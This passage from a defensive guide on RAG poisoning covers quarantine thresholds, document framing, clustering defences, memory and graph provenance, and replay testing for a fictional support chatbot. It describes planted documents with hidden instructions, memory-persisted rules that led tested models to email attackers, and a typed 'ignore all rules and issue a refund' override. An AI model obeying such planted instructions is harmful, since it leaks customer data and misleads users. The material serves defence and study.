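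| Harm per day if good and withheld (W) | $12 | $800 |
| Quarantine if p is above | 6% | 82% |
| Expected harm of leaving it in use for a day, at p = 30% | $54 | $54 |
| Expected harm of withholding it for a day, at p = 30% | $8 | $560 |

At the same level of suspicion, Brackwell should quarantine the post but keep the guide in use. It should also review the guide immediately, because a review within the hour would cut the expected harm of keeping it in use from $54 to about $2. If Brackwell has an earlier, clean version of the guide, it can switch to that and lose almost nothing.

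Popularity alone does not justify leaving a suspect document in use. The guide's threshold is high because tampering would harm only a few of its many readers. If the altered line misled all 200 customers, H would be $12,000 and the threshold would fall to 6%, the same as for the post.

Either cost can be much larger than in this example. A hidden instruction that makes the chatbot send out customer records could do far more than $60 of harm per session, and a chatbot that can no longer retrieve the returns policy might invent one. OWASP's guide describes a case, with no attacker involved, in which Air Canada's chatbot made up a policy on bereavement fares and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer. *CamoDocs* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks, found that some defences that remove a lot of retrieved text make RAG substantially less useful when answers depend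 on retrieval.

The recurrence score doesn't supply p directly. A smoothed flag rate of 54% doesn't mean a 54% chance that the document is planted. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

odds of planted = prior odds × P(flags | planted) / P(flags | innocent).

Suppose one forum post in 10,000 is planted, every session that uses a planted post is attacked, and the detector catches 80% of attacks. Its false-flag rate is 1%, except on refunds, where it is 5%.

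| Flags | False-flag rate | Probability that the post is planted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4 sessions | 1% | 91% |
| 3 in 4 sessions | 5% | 8% |
| 2 in 5 sessions | 1% | 0.5% |

Brackwell would quarantine the first two posts and leave the third in use. The second is only just above the 6% threshold, so a small error in the assumed costs or the prior would reverse that decision. The calculation also treats false flags as independent, which they often aren't. Once reviewers have read a few hundred suspect documents, Brackwell should check how many at each level of p were planted.

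These thresholds are for quarantine, which Brackwell can undo in minutes. Brackwell should delete a document only after a reviewer has found something wrong with it.

A system can also demote a document, ranking it lower without removing it. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) takes this approach for a tool that classifies network traffic by comparing it with past records. Demotion would suit a mildly suspicious post about returns, since a dozen good passages could take its place. It would do little about a post on an obscure firmware fault, which may be the best match even with a lower score.

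### Removing a passage, a document or a whole source

Japan's AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends isolating the smallest possible unit and warns that an operator who cannot isolate the problem files or tables may have to shut down the entire system. Brackwell's admission records let it choose among three units to isolate.

Removing a single passage makes sense when an attacker has inserted a paragraph into a long manual, because the rest of the manual stays available. In the RAGtrap test, deleting whole documents removed more genuine passages than planted ones. But the reviewer also has to read the neighbouring passages, because the system may have split the attacker's text across two passages. Brackwell also needs to correct the manual itself, or the false paragraph will return the next time the system indexes the manual.

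For a forum reply, the document is usually the right unit, since the attacker wrote all of it.

Removing everything from a source is justified when the source exists only for the attack. If netfix_88 opened its account in September and has posted five replies, all with the same phone number, Brackwell loses nothing by removing them all. If a customer's account was stolen, however, Brackwell can use the admission times to remove only what the account posted after the theft and keep the years of good advice from before it.

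If the source field contains only the forum's web address, removing that source would delete every customer's posts because of one attacker, which is unfair to the other customers and to anyone who needs their answers. It also may not stop the attacker, who can post the same text on another site that Brackwell indexes. Blocking one account may not stop the attacker either.

Brackwell also cannot expect software to sort the good posts from the bad ones. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024), a security review of a working RAG system, notes that people want retrieval over websites, comments and user-supplied documents. It argues that no algorithm can perfectly judge whether a forum post is misleading or malicious, so any sufficiently useful system will index some bad content. Brackwell will probably have to keep the forum and remove planted posts as it finds them.

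### Framing an innocent document

An attacker can also use the recurrence score to get a good document removed. Suppose a Brackwell page explains that customers don't need a code to return a router. The attacker wants the page removed because it competes with the planted post for a place in the results.

The system normally uses the page in 50 sessions, and false flags give it a flag rate of about 1%. The attacker starts 30 new sessions, asks about return codes in each one, and then types an obvious attack, such as an order to ignore all rules and issue a refund. The detector flags all 30 sessions, and the page is in the record of every one. Its flag rate is now

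(0.5 + 30) / (50 + 30) = 38%.

Smoothing with 20 imaginary sessions lowers this only to 31%. The attacker has planted nothing, and the whole attack might take an afternoon. Popular pages are harder to frame. The setup guide has 3,000 sessions, so pushing it to the same flag rate would take about 1,800 staged ones.

Counting each customer only once per document, as Brackwell should already do, would lower the page's flag rate to about 3% if all 30 sessions came from one account. The attacker could respond by opening 30 accounts. Brackwell could then count only accounts with a purchase, but it would lose evidence from real victims who use the chatbot without logging in. It would also have to use the table linking sessions to customers for routine scoring, when it had planned to open that table only to warn people.

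Brackwell should also discount sessions in which the user typed the attack, which would remove all 30 flags and return the page to 1%. The Coalition for Secure AI makes a similar distinction in a playbook for prompt injection. Responders suspend the session and review the prompts if the injection came from the user, and re-score or filter the document if it came from retrieved web content.

An attacker who knows about the discount can avoid it by filing 30 false complaints, which contain no typed attack. The discount can also hide a real attack. A planted post might tell customers to paste a certain line into the chat, and if that line looks like an injection, Brackwell would blame the customers and clear the post.

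The strongest protection is to require evidence against the document itself. This could be a false statement, a hidden instruction, or a rerun in which the document causes the bad answer without the user's hostile message. There is no such evidence against the framed page. But checking takes staff time, and customers can still receive a false number while a real planted post waits for review. A reviewer may also find nothing wrong with one half of a two-part attack like Thornton's.

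Brackwell can limit the delay by quarantining documents based on the score but deleting them only when there is evidence in the document itself. If the system uses the framed page in about three sessions a day, a one-day quarantine costs about $12. The attacker could repeat the trick every week, so after clearing the page Brackwell should ignore the page's old flags and require stronger evidence before withholding it again. That protection should apply only to the exact text the reviewer read. If anyone edits the page, its content hash changes and it loses its cleared status.

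## Attacks that recurrence and provenance records miss

The recurrence score works when a planted document appears in several sessions, something flags most of those sessions, and the log lists the document in each of them. If any of these conditions fails, the attack can go unnoticed.

| Blind spot | What Brackwell's records contain | Best available reply |
|---|---|---|
| The document attacks only once | At most one flagged session | Act on a single flag if the label is precise enough |
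| Many documents share one attack | One or two flags per document | Count flags by group of similar documents |
| Nobody reports the false answer | No flags | Compare answers with known facts |
| The harm comes in a later session | Flags on sessions that never retrieved the document | Record sources in memory entries |
| Text reaches the prompt without its source | Flagged sessions with no trace of the document | Record sources for everything the system derives from documents |
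| A web page changes after the visit | An address that now leads to harmless text | Save the text that the model read |

### A document that attacks only once

An attacker might write a forum post for one person, such as the finance manager of a shop that sells Brackwell's routers, or for a question that one customer asks each year. The harm is then done before flags against the post can accumulate. Even for a question asked once a week, a weak detector could need half a year to collect enough flags.

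More precise labels can partly make up for the lack of repetition. Suppose, as before, that one forum post in 10,000 is planted and the detector catches 80% of attacks. The detector flags a session in which one passage came from a forum post and the rest came from Brackwell's own manuals. The post has appeared in no other session. If the label has a false-flag rate of 1%, the probability that the post is planted rises only to 0.8%. If the flag comes from a narrow rule with a false-flag rate of 0.01%, such as a ban on emailing customer records to outsiders, the probability rises to 44%, far above the 6% at which Brackwell would quarantine a forum post. Attribution can then test the post on that one session, because it doesn't require a history of earlier sessions.

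This does little against a false fact, which breaks no rule about actions. It also comes too late to help the victim, and when an attack targets only one person, there are no later victims to protect. Against such attacks, Brackwell has to rely on defences that act before the harm, such as checking documents at admission and requiring a person to approve sensitive actions.

### One attack spread over many documents

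Suppose the attacker replaces the single post with 40 similar posts from 40 accounts, and each post appears in a different one of the 40 attacked sessions. The detector flags 32 of those sessions, so 32 posts each have one flag in one session. Each of these posts has a smoothed flag rate of 6%, the same as the innocent manual page in the earlier example.

Brackwell can instead count the flagged and unflagged sessions that used at least one document from a group G, then calculate the usual scores. Together, the 40 posts have 32 flags in 40 sessions, the same as the single planted post.

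To do this, Brackwell has to find the groups. *CleanBase* presents a method that needs only the corpus, with no session data:

1. Embed every document and link it to its ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.
2. Take a random half of the links and calculate the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of their similarities. Delete every link in the corpus whose similarity is not above μ + 2.5σ.
3. Find the cliques, which are sets of at least three documents that all link to one another, and mark every document in a clique as malicious.

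Without the second step, the method marked over 99% of the honest documents in the two corpora where the researchers tested this.

They tested the full method on six corpora, ranging from about 5,000 to 5.4 million documents. The table gives averages over the six.

| Attack | Planted documents missed | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks that plant plain instructions | 0–2% | 75–85% | 5–8% |
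| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 6% | 53% | 8% |
| PoisonedRAG, tuned to the retriever | 34% | 58% | 30% |
| GASLITEing | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Phantom | 17% | 40% | 12% |

In the GASLITEing and Phantom attacks, each planted text covers several questions. CleanBase missed more of the tuned PoisonedRAG texts than of the untuned ones because tuning brings each text closer to the question without making the texts resemble one another. Changing the embedding model also raised the share of untuned PoisonedRAG texts that CleanBase missed on the Natural Questions corpus, from 10% with its default model to 93% with another.

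It wrongly marked an average of 1.9% of honest documents, which on Natural Questions amounts to about 48,000, far too many for Brackwell's staff to review. Deleting them all had almost no effect on ordinary questions, because other documents covered the same facts. The system retrieved 53.6% of the relevant documents instead of 53.9%.

The researchers also wrote questions about documents that CleanBase or one of two other detectors had wrongly marked. On those questions, deletion reduced the share retrieved from 94% to 85%. One of the other detectors made most of the mistakes on the larger corpora, so the loss was probably greater on questions about documents that CleanBase itself had wrongly marked.

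Brackwell could avoid that loss by using the cliques only as units for counting. A clique of honest manual pages would do no harm if sessions that used those pages were flagged at an ordinary rate. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, look for groups among the passages retrieved for a single question. Their defence works as follows:

1. Retrieve ten passages instead of five and drop near-duplicates.
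2. Measure the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour. Sort these distances, find the largest gap between two consecutive ones, and use its midpoint as the threshold.
3. Merge the closest passages into clusters until the remaining clusters are further apart than the threshold. If the threshold exceeds 0.702, a cap based on distances between honest passages, skip the merging and keep everything.
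4. Score every cluster of three or more passages and remove the one with the highest score.

The score is

S = r · log(n + 1) / σ,

where r is the cluster's similarity to the question, n is its number of passages and σ is now their average distance from the cluster's centre. The formula also includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

One test question was about an award that the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel won in 1992. Five planted passages contained a false answer. Their nearest-neighbour distances were between 0.32 and 0.36, and those of the five other passages were between 0.61 and 0.95. The threshold was therefore 0.49, and the planted passages formed one cluster while the others stayed separate.

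Jiao and colleagues examined three attacks on 100 questions from each of three question sets. In 862 of these 900 cases (96%), all the retrieved planted passages fell into a single cluster. The table shows the percentage for each combination of attack and question set.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 100% | 100% | 90% |
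| PoisonedRAG, tuned to the retriever | 96% | 94% | 82% |
| PoisonCraft | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The defence removed 87% to 100% of the planted passages and at most 10% of the honest ones. With the defence in place, average success rates across six models were 1% to 8% for the untuned PoisonedRAG attack, depending on the question set, and 6% to 16% for the tuned one. Without a defence, the untuned attack succeeded 23% to 40% of the time against GPT-4o and 77% to 87% of the time against an older Llama model.

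Legitimate passages can form clusters too. When the researchers added reworded copies of correct passages and no poisoned ones, GuardRAG removed 36% of the legitimate passages, and accuracy fell to 72%, from 90% with the original passages. In another case, five passages placed the town of Macungie in the wrong Pennsylvania county and four placed it in the right one. The threshold was 0.697, just under the cap, so all nine formed one cluster. GuardRAG removed them all and left only an apartment listing. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training.

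At a help desk, dozens of honest tickets may describe the same refund in slightly different words, so removing the tightest cluster could discard the best evidence. This is another reason to count by group and let a person decide what to remove. Brackwell would also need the same correction for subject as for single documents.

CleanBase and GuardRAG both need at least three similar texts, so neither can group an attack that uses only one or two. Attackers can also disperse their texts to avoid forming a group. In the hardest tests, CleanBase missed 96% of the planted documents, and 23% of attacks succeeded against GuardRAG. Brackwell can also look for other connections, such as a shared phone number or link, or a batch of new accounts that all posted on the same night.

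### Linking sessions by what the chatbot did

Planted documents with nothing visible in common may still have similar effects. If several of them contain hidden instructions to steal customer data, the chatbot might look up an order, read the customer's address and send an email in each affected session. Park and colleagues' method for linking attacks across AI agents could help find such sessions.

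It counts short sequences of tool calls, noting whether each call succeeded, and short sequences of characters in the user's prompt. For two sessions s and s′, the linking score is

K(s, s′) = 0.6 · tool similarity + 0.4 · style similarity,

where both similarities are cosines. The method also measures timing, but its weight is zero because it did not improve the results.

The full score's 40% weight on writing style would not help with Brackwell's victims, who share no style. Tool use alone reached an AUC of 0.78 on the synthetic benchmark, compared with 0.82 for the full score. In a harder test, sessions from the same attacker differed in style, while sessions from different attackers shared one. The full score's AUC fell to 0.60, while tool use alone reached 0.69. On traces from two real agent frameworks, the full score reached between 0.66 and 0.71.

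An AUC of about 0.7 is too low to label sessions automatically, and Park and colleagues recommend the method only for ranking sessions that people will review. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of sessions. Brackwell's 10,000 sessions make about 50 million pairs, while the 132 flagged sessions in the earlier example make 8,646.

The study assumed that the agents shared no retrieval memory and that the attacker reached each one separately. A planted document in a shared corpus breaks both assumptions, so these figures are only a rough guide for Brackwell. The method also can't link sessions in which the chatbot only repeated a false fact, since its tool calls would be the same as usual.

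### False answers that nobody reports

Suppose a forum post says that Brackwell's warranty lasts one year when it lasts two. A customer whose router fails after 18 months asks the chatbot, believes the answer and buys a new router. She sees no reason to complain, so her session isn't flagged. As unflagged sessions like hers accumulate, the post's smoothed flag rate falls below the base rate, and the post looks safer than a document with no history.

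Answers based on poisoned documents can be convincing. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes an attack on an assistant that answers questions about UK building standards. Planted passages reduced the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 68%. The share of answers in firm language, such as "must" or "shall", fell only from 63% to 59%, so a builder could not have recognised the wrong answers by their tone.

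In a smaller test with three building rules, the planted text was a fake notice saying that a 2026 amendment had changed a measurement. All 18 answers presented the fake value as current. Yet the automatic scoring marked ten as correct and eight as partly correct, because the answers also contained the true value. One typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm from the 2019 edition, then said that the amendment had raised it to 900 mm.

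Brackwell can add other important facts, such as the warranty and return periods, to its approved list of phone numbers and links, and check answers against those too. It can also ask the chatbot about these facts every night and check the replies. As the fake amendments show, the check has to establish which value the answer tells the customer to use, not just whether the right number appears in the text.

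These checks cover only what Brackwell already knows. If a forum post is the only source on an obscure firmware fault, there may be no official answer to compare it with, and someone would have to test the suggested fix on a router.

### Harm in a later session

Some assistants have a persistent memory, where they save notes in one session and read them in another. A planted document can get an instruction into those notes, and the assistant may act on it weeks later. In CSTM-Bench, the attacker types the pieces of a split attack into several sessions, but with a memory attack, every session can involve an ordinary user who is unaware of the attack.

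Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested this with four sessions:

1. The user asks the assistant to find company rules in the corpus and save them. The corpus contains a planted "rule" about copying emails to an outside address, and the assistant may save it.
2. The user makes an unrelated request.
3. The user makes another unrelated request.
4. The user asks for a project status email. The assistant reads its notes and may send a copy to the attacker.

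The software wiped the conversation history between sessions but kept the notes. Of 29 commercial models, seven sent the attacker an email in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 more did so in some runs. The tools were simulated and the corpus held only three documents, so the tests measure what happens after retrieval but not how often a planted document gets retrieved.

The recurrence score links a flag to the documents retrieved in the same session, but in this attack the flag and the retrieval occur in different sessions. In Leong's more detailed tests on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1, the model did not search the corpus in the fourth session in any of the 250 successful attacks where the notes were available. A detector might flag that session for the outgoing email, but its retrieval log would be empty. The first session, which did retrieve the planted document, looks harmless.

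Suppose Brackwell gives its chatbot a memory, and a planted post gets an instruction into the notes of 40 customers. Each customer returns once, the chatbot acts on the instruction, and the detector flags 32 of these later sessions. None of the 40 earlier sessions that retrieved the post were flagged. With the earlier settings, the post's smoothed flag rate is 0.4%, below the base rate of 1.3%.

To repair the join, the system can store document identifiers in every memory entry. Let M(s) be the entries that the model reads in session s, and let src(e) be the documents in the prompt when the model wrote entry e. The documents to count for session s are then

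D⁺(s) = D(s) ∪ ⋃ src(e), for all e in M(s).

The planted post now has 32 flags in 80 sessions, counting both the sessions that saved the instruction and those that acted on it. Its smoothed flag rate rises to 32%. If the model later rewrites or merges entries, the new entry has to inherit all the sources of the original entries.

Each entry in the notes needs to list its own sources because the log may be gone by the time an instruction takes effect. When the user asked only for a draft, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent the attacker anything in 40 runs each. When the user supplied the content and asked the assistant to send the email, they sent something to the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. An instruction can therefore stay in the notes until a user makes a request that triggers it.

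Tracing a saved note to its sources also has weaknesses. Every passage in the prompt when the model saved the note counts as a source, so four innocent documents may receive the same flags as the planted post. If the chatbot reads the same note in every session, the note's sources will also appear in every session, and their flag rates will move towards the base rate.

Brackwell's software also has to act on the provenance, because showing it to the model may have no effect. When Leong labelled recalled notes as unvalidated, both OpenAI models still sent the email in all 50 runs. A firmer system prompt instruction not to act on email rules from memory stopped GPT-5.1 in all 50 runs but GPT-4.1-mini in none.

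Removing the tool that reads notes had a useful side effect. GPT-5.1 still sent the email in 74 of 99 runs, but in all 74 it had searched the corpus again and found the planted document there. In those runs, the ordinary retrieval log would have connected the document with the harm. (Leong collected them before fixing a bug in the memory tool, so the rate itself is uncertain.)

Brackwell could also inspect the notes without waiting for a flagged session. In the tests where the user asked the model to send the email, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 emailed the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where their notes contained a plain forwarding instruction, and in none of the 23 runs where the notes held a warning, a request to verify the rule or no mention of the address. A nightly search for outside email addresses in the chatbot's memory might find such an instruction before anyone triggers it.

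### Text that reaches the prompt without its source

Provenance can also disappear within a single session. The building-standards assistant in He's thesis runs on LightRAG, an open-source system. When LightRAG indexes a document, a language model extracts the things the document mentions and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each, which together form a graph. When a user asks a question, LightRAG puts both passages and descriptions in the prompt, but the descriptions carry no record of which documents they came from.

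The thesis tested a filter that ranks passages by provenance and in practice excludes any passage whose document is missing from an official list. Against an attack on the graph, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 16% to 2% and raised the share of targeted questions answered correctly from 42% to 86%. In one test, which also used two other defences, the filter let no passage from the 360 planted documents into the 2,876 that reached the model.

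A further experiment showed that text could still get through. It used a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire safety rules and 20 questions that depended on it. Without the amendment in the index, the assistant answered three questions correctly. With the amendment indexed but missing from the official list, it answered 17 correctly, even though the filter excluded every passage of the amendment. Adding the amendment to the list made no real difference, as the assistant then answered 16 correctly.

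For 16 of the questions, the amendment had distinctive wording that could be traced in the prompt. With the amendment off the list, that wording appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 and never in the passages. Planted text also entered the prompt through the graph descriptions. The thesis examined two poisoned questions that the assistant still got wrong with the filter on, and all six captured prompts had the false claim in their graph descriptions.

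If Brackwell's chatbot worked this way, the retrieval log would list five legitimate passages for an answer that came from the forum post. The count could then point to the old ticket and the returns policy, while the post would have no flags. Quarantining the post's passages would not stop the false answers, because the descriptions would remain.

Brackwell can treat each description like a memory entry, with a list of its source documents, and log the descriptions that reach the prompt. The same rule should cover summaries, translations and cached answers. It can also refuse unregistered documents before indexing, as the thesis recommends, so that the model never writes descriptions from them. However, that would keep out most of the forum.

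If a description combines several documents and one turns out to be planted, deleting the description also loses information from the legitimate ones, so the system has to rewrite it from the remaining sources. A complete source list also doesn't help when a source is itself misleading, as when the insider in Patil's tests changed one number in a trusted document.

The evidence for this route comes from only 16 questions about one amendment and two questions about planted text, all on one system. But the cause is general, because any step that rewrites text can drop the link to its source unless the developers preserve it.

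### Web pages that change between visits

A chatbot that searches the live web reads pages that Brackwell does not store or control. The log might contain a page's address and the time of the visit, but the page can change an hour later. A site can also send one version to automated visitors and another to people. A reviewer who opens the address after a complaint may find an accurate guide to returns and decide the page is safe.

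Brackwell should therefore save the exact text that the model received, along with its hash. The reviewer can then read that text, and attribution can rerun the original answer. If 20,000 sessions a month each use five web pages, and the text of a page takes 5 KB, the copies add up to only 500 MB a month.

A page that changes on every visit has a new hash each time, so it is counted as a new document and never gets a second flag. Brackwell should count flags by address and by site as well as by exact text, although counting by site has the same weakness as treating the whole forum as one source.

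Saved copies also can't show what a live page will contain next time, so the page needs a new check whenever its text changes. For questions about money or account security, it may be safer to answer only from documents Brackwell has stored.

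## Testing the detector before relying on it

Most tests of RAG defences treat each question separately. The tester plants a few texts, asks the question they target, and records whether the system gave the attacker's answer. This is a reasonable way to test a filter that judges the text of each passage, but it can't test a recurrence detector, because each planted text appears in only one session. After that session, the planted forum post and the returns policy have each been flagged once, so the detector can't distinguish them.

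Asking the target question 50 times wouldn't help much, because the same five passages would come up each time and get the same score. The detector also needs ordinary traffic for comparison.

### What existing benchmarks supply

Brackwell can still borrow attacks from published benchmarks. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAG Security Bench, built by the group that developed RAGForensics. It has 13 attacks, seven defences and 15 datasets, with a shared set of 100 target questions for each category of attack. On Natural Questions, the basic PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62% of the time. A filter for improbable wording lowered the rate only to 60%, while TrustRAG, which filters passages and then resolves conflicts between them, cut it to 5%.

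When the benchmark's researchers added more correct texts about the target questions, the same attack's success rate fell to 11%, and it fell to 3% when they added even more. Brackwell should test on a full copy of its own corpus, because a sample with fewer correct documents would make attacks look easier than they are.

OpenRAG-Soc, which Guo and Wei (2026) describe in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, is closer to Brackwell's forum. It contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions hidden in places such as image descriptions and invisible characters. With no defence, models followed the instructions for 24.9% of questions. The rate fell to 4.7% when the system cleaned the HTML, removed invisible characters and made the model cite its passages.

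Each page in OpenRAG-Soc has a matching version without the attack. Brackwell could plant harmless versions too. If the detector quarantines the harmless version as often as the attack, it is probably reacting to the page's subject or the new account. Guo and Wei also checked the program that decides whether an attack succeeded against human labels on 1,200 answers. The program caught 89% of the successes, and 92% of the successes it reported were real.

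Both benchmarks score each question separately. RAG Security Bench includes multi-turn conversations, but it creates each one by splitting a target question into smaller questions and scores only the last turn.

### Replaying two months of traffic

Brackwell keeps customers' questions for 60 days, so it can replay about two months of sessions on a private copy of the system:

1. Start with the corpus as it stood two months ago, and add each later document on the date it really arrived.
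2. Use the first month to set the quarantine threshold, then leave the threshold alone.
3. Plant marker documents on different dates in the second month. A marker should look like an attack without being able to hurt anyone. For example, a forum reply could invent a returns code and give a phone number that Brackwell owns but doesn't publish.
4. Ask the logged questions in their original order and run the retriever again for each one. If the passages match those in the log, the old answer and flags can stand. Otherwise, the model has to answer again and the session detector has to judge the new answer.
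5. Score the documents at the end of each day, using only the flags that would have arrived by then.
6. Quarantine documents that exceed the threshold, and keep them out of later searches for as long as a review normally takes. Then delete or restore them.

The markers should include the types of attack that recurrence handles badly, such as a post that appears only once or a false fact that nobody reports. No customer reads the replayed answers, so Brackwell has to simulate complaints. It can take their frequency and delay from past incidents, and try several values if it has few incidents.

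The other labels should come from the real session detector, including its mistakes. Random errors at the same average rate would make the test too easy, because real errors often repeat on the same document. If the old log contains a real planted document, the test will count finding it as a false alarm, so someone should read the highest-scoring documents labeled "good".

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, which studies systems that make new documents available before checking them. They queried a collection of 600 newsgroup posts at a fixed rate and added planted texts partway through. When the checks fell behind, the planted texts were retrieved a median of 34 times. Hiding every document still unchecked after one second reduced the median to seven.

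Those figures assume that the checker never approves a planted text. When the researchers made it wrongly approve one, two or three, the median rose from 7 to 9, 13 and 15 respectively. They then replayed the decisions of a real detector, which had caught 125 of 128 attacks of the kind it was built for but only 4 of 64 of another kind. In each replay of 300 new items, the detector wrongly approved 38, all of which were still available at the end. The delays in this test last seconds, and the detector judges each document by its text, so no evidence builds up across sessions. But the results show how misleading a replay with perfect labels would be.

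Planting too many markers at once also distorts the results. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this on a collection of 5,183 scientific documents in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. Keyword search put a relevant document in the top ten for 80% of questions with no planted texts, 74% with five texts planted for one question at a time, and 55% with five planted for each of the 300 questions together. In the last case, planted texts made up 22% of the corpus, and those planted for one question interfered with the results for others. Brackwell would do better to plant ten markers, replay the month, and then repeat with ten new ones.

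The markers shouldn't copy logged questions word for word, because an attacker has to guess how customers will phrase their questions. Sung and colleagues tested partial overlap on long questions, with five planted texts per question and a search that matched both keywords and meaning. Texts containing two random words from the question reached the top ten for 40% of questions, and texts containing four did so for 90%.

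### Five measures

The measure closest to the harm is the number of attacked sessions before a planted document is quarantined. If the detector never finds a document, Brackwell should count all of that document's attacked sessions up to the end of the replay. Leaving out the missed documents would make a detector look fast when it had found only the easy ones.

Brackwell should measure the share of planted documents found among those the system used at least once, and report the others separately because the detector had no chance to find them. Finding a document after a one-time attack shouldn't count as success. Azarafrooz likewise gives credit only for detection before the harmful action.

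Good documents withheld need weighting by use. For each good document d in quarantine, let u(d) be its normal number of sessions per day and t(d) the days it was unavailable. The total is

withheld use = Σ u(d) · t(d).

If the setup guide, which appears in 200 sessions a day, is unavailable for two days, this total rises by 400. It rises by six if the missing document is a forum post that appears in three sessions a day.

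The number of answers lost is the number of questions that the system answered correctly before a quarantine but not after it. It is usually smaller than the withheld use, because another document may contain the same fact. Both depend on whether the quarantine removes whole sources, batches or single items. In a test by Xu and colleagues, all three methods caught every planted text, but the collateral removal of clean items was about 83% for whole sources, 43% for batches and zero for single items.

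Reviewer hours should include time spent on both planted documents and false alarms. If there are more suspect documents than reviewers can handle, the replay should let them queue, because the delay keeps good documents out of use.

### Reading a set of results

The numbers in this table are invented. They are totals for four replays of the same month, with ten markers in each replay. The table compares two thresholds with a simple alternative in which staff read the documents behind each complaint.

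| Invented results | Complaints only | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted posts found, of 40 | 14 | 26 | 32 |
| Attacked sessions before quarantine, median per post | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| Attacked sessions before quarantine, total | 1,420 | 760 | 610 |
| Good documents withheld | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Withheld use | 0 | 60 | 700 |
| Answers lost | 0 | 12 | 310 |
| Reviewer hours | 55 | 6 | 15 |

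Either threshold finds poisoned documents faster and with less staff time than reading complaints does. Choosing between the two thresholds is harder. The low threshold prevents 150 more attacked sessions than the high one, which saves $9,000 at the earlier assumed loss of $60 each. It also loses 298 more answers at $4 each and takes nine more reviewer hours at $50 an hour. These added costs total about $1,600, so the low threshold appears to be much the better choice.

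But the test had ten planted posts a month. If Brackwell faces only one a month, the benefit falls to $900 while the cost of false alarms hardly changes, so the high threshold is better. Brackwell can't estimate the true number of attacks from the replay, because it chose how many markers to plant.

A few documents can also account for most of the failures, which the totals don't show. Suppose the eight posts that the low threshold missed account for 420 of its 610 attacked sessions, and all eight give a false warranty period that no customer reported. Lowering the threshold further wouldn't find them, but checking answers against the real warranty might. If the setup guide accounts for 400 of the 700 withheld uses, Brackwell could review that guide before withholding it and keep the low threshold for everything else.

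Forty poisoned posts is a small sample. If the detector finds 32 of them, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 90%. That interval applies only to attacks like those in the test.

### When a good ranking hides a bad threshold

Many studies summarise a detector by its AUC, which reflects only how it ranks documents. A quarantine decision also needs a threshold. Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter to score retrieved documents and tested it on a medical corpus, where the planted texts were much shorter than the genuine ones. The filter caught all of the planted texts with no false alarms. When they padded the planted texts to normal length with shuffled words, the AUC was still 0.95, but the filter missed 98.6% of them at its usual threshold.

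The filter had learned to give short documents higher suspicion scores. Padding lowered the planted texts' scores below the threshold, though most still scored higher than the genuine documents. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, the filter would have missed 32% of the planted texts.

The recurrence score could fail in the same way. In the earlier example, planted post P had a smoothed flag rate of 54% because the session detector caught 80% of attacks. If a new type of attack cut detection to 20%, P would have eight flags in 40 sessions and a smoothed rate of 14%. P would still rank far above the returns policy, whose rate is under 3%, but a threshold of 40% would no longer catch it. Brackwell should repeat the replay with a weaker session detector to see whether its threshold still works.

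Kumar and Sahaym also found that many test attacks contain giveaways. The published PoisonedRAG code puts the target question at the start of every planted text. When they deleted only the question, the retriever still fetched 93% of the texts, but the miss rate of RAGuard, a published filter they rebuilt, rose from 19% to 76%. Of the 21 evaluations they surveyed, at least eight used planted texts that contained the question, and five others used texts with a different giveaway, such as repetition or unusual length. Brackwell's markers should match ordinary forum posts in length and wording.

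The filter that Kumar and Sahaym built themselves did worst on padded texts, but another type of model trained on the same features caught all of them. They also used only 40 test questions per corpus. Even so, a buyer who saw only the filter's AUC of 0.95 would not have known that it let nearly all the padded texts through.

### Whether customers get the right answer

A detector can remove the planted text and still leave the customer without an answer. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published code on the top five passages for each of 100 questions. It removed 99% of the planted passages, but for 84 of the questions it removed every passage, so the model had nothing to answer from.

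In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran each question with and without planted passages, each time with and without a defence. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, the undefended system gave 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. An adapted version of TrustRAG prevented 20 of these, but the claim appeared in 20 other answers that had not contained it without the defence, so the total was still 60. If they had counted only prevented attacks, they would have reported that the defence stopped a third of them.

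Searching for the claim's wording was misleading too. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed answers and found that 14 of the 20 new ones mentioned the claim only to question or reject it. A language model then judged whether each answer endorsed the claim. By that measure, the attack succeeded 35 times without the defence and 11 times with it. A simpler defence, a prompt warning the model about unreliable evidence, raised the number of successful attacks from 35 to 61.

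The drop from 35 to 11 is an improvement, but it doesn't show that users got correct answers. For 147 of 200 HotpotQA questions with no planted passages, the judge could not decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct, compared with 80 for the undefended system. Dahal and Xiong therefore leave open whether the defence preserves correct answers.

Brackwell should run the same four versions of each affected question and record whether each one produces the correct answer, the attacker's answer, a different wrong answer, or no answer. Quarantining the forum post removes the false phone number, but the customer is still badly served if the next passage describes the returns rules for a different product.

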